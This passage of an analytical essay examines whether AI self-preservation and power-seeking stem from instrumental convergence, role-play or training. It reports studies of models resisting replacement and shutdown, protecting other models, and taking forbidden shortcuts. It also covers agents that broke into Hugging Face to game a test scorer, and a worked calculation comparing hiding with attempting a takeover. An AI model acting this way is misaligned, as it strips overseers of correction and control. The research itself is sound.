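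Role-play is an even bigger problem for *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 23 models to decide whether to replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model saw the same scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed successor. The researchers counted a response as self-preservation bias if the model kept the current system when playing that role but replaced it when playing the successor. Thirteen models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4.

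The reversals show that the assigned role affects the decision, but a salesperson who changed employers might reverse their advice in the same way. The bias was weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model and stronger when it described the two as competitors, which fits both self-preservation and loyalty to an assigned employer. The researchers could test this by having the model speak for the maker of an old forklift and then for the maker of a new one. If it reversed its advice as often, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the reversals.

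Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect one another, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Instrumental convergence explains this less easily than it explains self-preservation, unless the other model is useful for the task.

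### Does training by reinforcement learning make it worse?

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to compare models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a model rewarded only for results could learn any step that helps produce them, whereas human raters can mark down steps they dislike.

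But the comparison is hard to interpret. Training on human feedback usually also involves reinforcement learning, with a reward based on people's ratings, and two finished models can differ in size, data and safety training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the benchmark as narrow, and say that such tests often use a single family of behaviour or special forms of pressure. Training copies of one model with different rewards and giving them the same tasks would be more informative.

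Other evidence is mixed. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that more training on human feedback was associated with a stronger stated preference for avoiding shutdown. Migliarini and colleagues found a bias of 76.6 per cent in the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, but 33.2 per cent in a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In the experiment by Alparslan and colleagues, instrumental behaviour first rose and then fell below its starting level as reinforcement learning continued.

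The Qwen result may have more to do with how much the model reasons than with how it was trained. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, the bias fell from 69.8 per cent at the lowest setting to 37.9 per cent at the highest, with no change in training. This fits hasty role-play better than calculated self-protection, which one might expect to increase with more reasoning.

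### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to finish an analysis before its virtual machine was shut down, and it could ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team.

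The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), with 210 runs in each of the eight conditions. The first and last counts below come directly from the paper, and the others are calculated from its percentages and total.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
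| Shortcut forbidden, critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with talk of an existential threat | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence here for an instrumental explanation, because only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. Dramatic language had almost no effect, which is some evidence against the idea that the model was imitating stories about AI. Confusion may have contributed when the rules were vague, but it can't explain everything. The researchers reviewed the runs with the help of an AI model and confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at the task. The tested model had tried the official procedure first in 74 of them, and had opened the relevant rules before acting in 69.

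The overall rate includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, as well as some shortcuts that had nothing to do with survival or resources. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each. Even when no honest route was left, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. GPT-5.5, for instance, reported the budget shortfall and left the task unfinished.

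In a follow-up where a procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test asked each agent to attack a practice program through one specified weakness. The people who wrote the test estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

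*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI risk evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had first described their motive as stealing solutions, but the agents could already produce the answers the test asked for. They believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

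METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 of the agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Most had several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally;
- 44 were exploring opportunistically;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and finding solutions or records in about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

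A survival drive doesn't explain this incident well. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own runs if the results would help the other agents. One that still had a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its willingness to risk its run is easy to explain if it valued the run mainly as a way to pass the test and thought it had little chance of passing. But concern for its own score doesn't explain why it would help the others.

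The test specified which weakness to use, and many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so they were not simply confused about their instructions. METR found no case, in the transcripts it checked on this point, where an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. However, some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and a researcher noted that in some cases they had been trained to collaborate.

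The agents' search for information, access and infrastructure looks like instrumental behaviour, including the kind of resource acquisition that Omohundro described. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That also sounds like a habit of persisting, and about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, so its report doesn't show how much was habit and how much was planning.

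The Decoder also reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. These incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their authority during real work or testing, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody has published a count of the runs in which agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

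### How to tell the explanations apart

Clarifying which instruction had priority removed resistance in DeepMind's experiment, but this does not show that the model had been confused. A confused model would comply after the clarification, but so would a model that had understood the conflict all along and cared more about obedience than about maths. Researchers could ask the model beforehand which instruction takes priority. If it answered correctly and still resisted, confusion would be an unlikely explanation.

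Several other changes to the maths test would help:

- **Make shutdown part of the task.** If the job is to check that the off switch works, an agent acting for the sake of the task should press it. One that values survival should hesitate.
- **Offer a replacement.** If another program will finish the problems equally well, an agent that only wants them solved has no reason to resist. One with a habit of finishing its own work may carry on anyway.
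- **Change the story.** If the switch will turn off a water pump that the task needs, the agent still has an instrumental reason to interfere, but the scene no longer resembles fiction about AI.

Developers could also train two small models, one with stories about rebellious machines and one without, and compare how they respond. In any of these tests, a model may recognise that the situation is artificial and behave differently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 runs, but could not count the runs in which a model noticed without mentioning it.

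### One model is not an orbit

A single goal, answering the maths questions, is enough to explain the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's results, because the test gives credit for answers and none for being switched off. Even a perfect explanation of those results would therefore not test the theorems about reward functions.

Compliance doesn't refute the theorems either, because they allow for exceptions and companies deliberately train models to follow instructions. The thirteen commercial models are also not a random sample of the rearrangements of one reward function. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) compares different companies' models and argues that specific training choices affect how much a model resists. If so, the share of models that resist reflects those choices.

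A prompt can give a language model a new goal without retraining. Researchers could therefore describe the five-state example to a model and run the earlier test with six arrangements of rewards by changing only the prompt. If the model chose the best lasting outcome each time, this would show that prompts can retarget it in the way Turner and Tadepalli require. To learn what goals the model had acquired in training, researchers would have to leave some of the rewards out of the prompt and see which outcomes it preferred.

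## What part do the theorems play in the case for AI risk?

Carlsmith (2021) set out the case for AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as six premises about what will happen by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

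| Premise | What a theorem could add |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | Nothing |
| 2. People will have strong incentives to build them | Nothing |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive | A reason to expect many faulty goals to favour power |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | A reason to expect trouble in unfamiliar situations |
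| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | A reason why people might fail to switch the systems off |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Nothing |

Carlsmith estimates each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities together. He arrived at about 5 per cent for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

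Even if one premise were proved conclusively, most of the case for AI risk would still depend on the others. Suppose someone gives premise 3 a probability of 40 per cent and reaches 5 per cent overall. Proving premise 3 would raise the total to 12.5 per cent if the other figures stayed the same. The theorems fall well short of proving it, because premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, whereas the theorems count reward functions without accounting for how likely designers are to write each one.

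Claims about "most" goals also don't combine in the way that Carlsmith's probabilities do. A commenter on Turner and Tadepalli's result showed that they can even go round in a circle. Suppose three options have these scores under three settings:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, each in two out of three settings. The commenter suspected that the main power-seeking results avoid such cycles.

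Carlsmith's argument assumes systems that plan, but not the optimal policies of the original theorem, because he tried not to rely on models of agents that maximise a utility function. He thinks people will build planning systems mainly because they are useful, but he warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a task. He would be considerably reassured to find that systems that don't plan could do the same work.

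### How later writers use the theorems

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, ask how this danger could arise from ordinary training methods. They consider a future system with human-level general abilities, which developers first train to predict large amounts of data and then reward according to human feedback. They argue that many goals would give the system a reason to seek power, training would reinforce such goals, and the system could then gain control of important sources of power.

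The theorems appear only under the first of these claims, and no later step uses the mathematics. Ngo and colleagues begin with Bostrom's informal thesis and Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They then cite Turner and colleagues for a formal statement of the thesis, and the later theorems as extensions. They summarize the result as saying that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments. This summary omits cases where the state with the most POWER is usually a detour.

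They expect a network to learn whichever goals most consistently go along with reward, rather than goals drawn at random. If human raters sometimes reward convincing falsehoods, for example, the network may learn to be convincing. Many real tasks also require resources, so training might reinforce gathering resources as a goal in itself. That goal would explain why the system sought more resources, without a theorem about instrumental convergence.

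They also limit the argument to goals with a broad scope, such as a long time horizon. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has a reason to survive only until it has fetched it. Their evidence that systems will learn broader goals is informal. For instance, a language model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. Most of this argument does not depend on the theorems.

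Hadshar gives the theorems more weight. In her 2023 review, she calls Bostrom's thesis simple and intuitively plausible, and cites all three theorem papers as formal proofs that the thesis holds for various kinds of AI system. She found no convincing real-world example of power-seeking, so most of her support for expecting it comes from the informal argument and the proofs.

The theorems aren't about power-seeking in Hadshar's sense. She takes her definition from Carlsmith, who means efforts to gain or keep power that the designers didn't intend and that result from problems with the system's objectives. The theorems don't take designers' intentions into account. If designers reward the five-state agent for delivering coffee at A, going to hub seeks POWER but is also what they want. Her summary of Krakovna and Kramar, that agents which learn a goal are likely to seek power, also leaves out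 their assumption that training is equally likely to produce any training-compatible goal.

Krakovna herself was more cautious when Hadshar interviewed her and five other researchers working on existential risk from AI. She gave about 60 per cent of the weight to theoretical arguments and about 40 per cent to empirical examples, but admitted that she was partly making the numbers up. She found instrumental convergence a very clear argument but was uncertain how goal-directed future systems would become, and her own theorem assumes that they have goals.

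### Thorstad's charge of premise shifting

In Thorstad's view, researchers turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** there are several values, such as power, that would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values.
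- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

His example of a bank robbery he wouldn't commit shows how the first two claims differ. The third is much stronger than the second. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. He thinks so few seek to rule the world partly because most people find the idea unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail. He says Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, but many writers state only the first.

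One way to close the gap is to argue that AI systems will be misaligned, with goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in this sense. A catastrophe would require worse misalignment, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values its other goals so much that they outweigh even a large penalty for it. For example, an agent could count disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 and still do it to make 1,000 paperclips worth 1 each. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals, but he finds no good argument that they will be this extreme.

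He objects that Turner and colleagues changed the premise. On his reading, their result supports the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will also resist shutdown. This would help with premise 5, because it is a reply to people who expect to be able to switch such a system off. But it assumes that the agent has those goals, which he disputes.

Thorstad considers two ways of using the theorem to support the disputed premise. The first is that an agent might take everything people have to keep its own options open. He answers with Gallow's point that removing people might leave fewer options, and adds that an agent can value options without being willing to do anything to get them. The second is that the theorem already shows that agents will seek power. But "power" in the theorem only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want for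 a purpose such as saving the whales.

He is right that Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others. But he describes their result too narrowly, because it also covers agents whose goals wouldn't disempower humanity. If the conditions hold, most rearrangements of a whale-saving reward function also favour staying on, so the result is relevant before anyone has shown that an agent wants to rule.

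### Why avoiding correction matters

Suppose designers reward a whale-saving agent for the number of whales visible in satellite images, and it starts painting whales on the sea. They would normally notice, switch the agent off and fix the reward, but if the agent resists, they may be unable to do so. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. He counts resisting shutdown as unintended behaviour, so a theorem about shutdown could bear on premises 3 and 4 as well as 5, although the damage in this example would fall far short of the trillion-dollar threshold.

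Ngo and colleagues say the conflict might grow because people would use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which would give the system a reason to take that power away. Thorstad accepts that Turner and colleagues' argument would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. But it might not be necessary, because an agent might just copy itself to another computer and hide.

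How well hiding works depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an agent values each year of being off at 0.6 and each year of staying on at 0.9. If it hides, people have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding it and switching it off. It could instead try to disempower everyone, which would make it safe for good if it succeeded and get it switched off at once if it failed. With γ = 0.9 per year, the totals are:

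- 6 for accepting shutdown;
- 7.58 for hiding;
- 6 + 3r for the takeover attempt, where r is its chance of success.

This agent prefers to hide unless r is above about 53 per cent. An agent that maximises long-run average reward prefers to attempt a takeover however small r is. It gains nothing by hiding, because somebody will find it eventually. But if a hidden agent were permanently safe, hiding would be at least as good as attempting a takeover.

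All three versions of this agent have a reason to avoid shutdown, and a theorem could support that part of the argument. Whether that reason leads the agent to attempt a takeover depends on how patient it is, how persistent its pursuers are, and what else it values. The example leaves out any weight the agent might give to harming people.

Ngo and colleagues doubt that other values would reliably restrain an agent. They accept that a system may learn good goals along with bad ones, and imagine one that values both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it searches through enough ways to make money, it will probably find some that it considers honest and we don't. This is a good reason to doubt that any decent scruple would be enough, but it is a much clearer reason to expect fraud than to expect humans to lose control.

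### Ngo's criticism of optimal policies

Richard Ngo, who cites the theorems, had earlier criticised them in an online exchange with Turner. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo thought this was probably true of a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans and was then trained on a random reward function. But he thought a new neural network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck in mediocre behaviour and never form goals. He also argued that people would control the rewards throughout the development from such a network to a highly intelligent agent.

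Ngo also argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. If we judge humans by reproductive success, he reasoned, the best possible arrangement of neurons would presumably include vast knowledge from birth, but we can't learn anything from that about how people actually behave. He compared an optimal policy in a small problem to a cheat sheet, which can be mistaken for skill. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wouldn't take over the world.

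Turner replied that simple models are a reasonable place to start, like a physicist's spherical cow. He also argued that we can sometimes predict what a capable agent *won't* do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if ordinary people can see that shutdown is a bad way to achieve most goals, a superintelligent agent can see it too. He admitted that this reasoning has limits. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, nearly every goal would make those actions optimal, but a real agent might never discover them.

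The Kasparov argument is a good answer to the objection that trained agents aren't optimal, because a player doesn't have to be perfect to avoid an obvious blunder. Turner and Tadepalli later proved results that don't require optimality either. But we can predict Kasparov's play only because we know that he wants to win. Ngo also objected that the goals a network learns may be very different from the reward functions that the theorems count. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important, and said that the theorems described superintelligent agents only if those agents had learned the goal their designers specified.

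### Turner's reassessment

By the time Turner posted the 2022 paper online, he had more doubts than appear in it and was more interested in shard theory, an account of how training builds up an agent's values. He had also hesitated to share the result because he thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and feared that the paper would encourage them.

In the same post, Turner wrote that the original paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent pursues, and that the new one did so to a lesser degree. He called optimal policies a red herring for alignment and said he had added disclaimers to the original, though he was still proud of it. He thought the new theorems had a chance of applying to realistic agents and would be a better way to explain concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers.

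Turner later added to his exchange with Ngo that he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies. He wrote that not listening was "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful. But he still thought the theorems were informative about an agent that plans by using an internal utility function to choose among the outcomes it considers.

On this reading, the numbers 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 in the five-state example describe how the agent itself ranks off, A and B when it plans, rather than what the designers reward. The swapping proof still works, but applying it to a trained network now requires evidence that the network contains such a ranking. Ngo and colleagues describe some signs that networks can learn the parts needed for this kind of planning. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned human concepts such as king safety, and some networks trained to drive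 in a simple racing game also learned to predict the results of their actions. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far networks trained without an explicit model of the world already plan towards goals of their own, but they expect such planning to become much more common.

This helps explain why Ngo could co-author a paper that cites the theorems. The paper argues separately that training will produce systems with internal goals, so its case doesn't depend on inferring this from a result about optimal policies. The theorems then give a precise version of a thesis Ngo and his co-authors already accept on other grounds.

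Critics still treat the theorems as an important part of the debate. In 2026, Thorstad focused his criticism on the original model because most later theorems build on it. He took his wording of the wider argument from Carlsmith's 2025 version. He concludes that the argument needs more specific assumptions about how AI systems work, how they learn and what they learn from. Ngo and colleagues already make many such assumptions, so he disagrees with them mostly about whether training will produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe.
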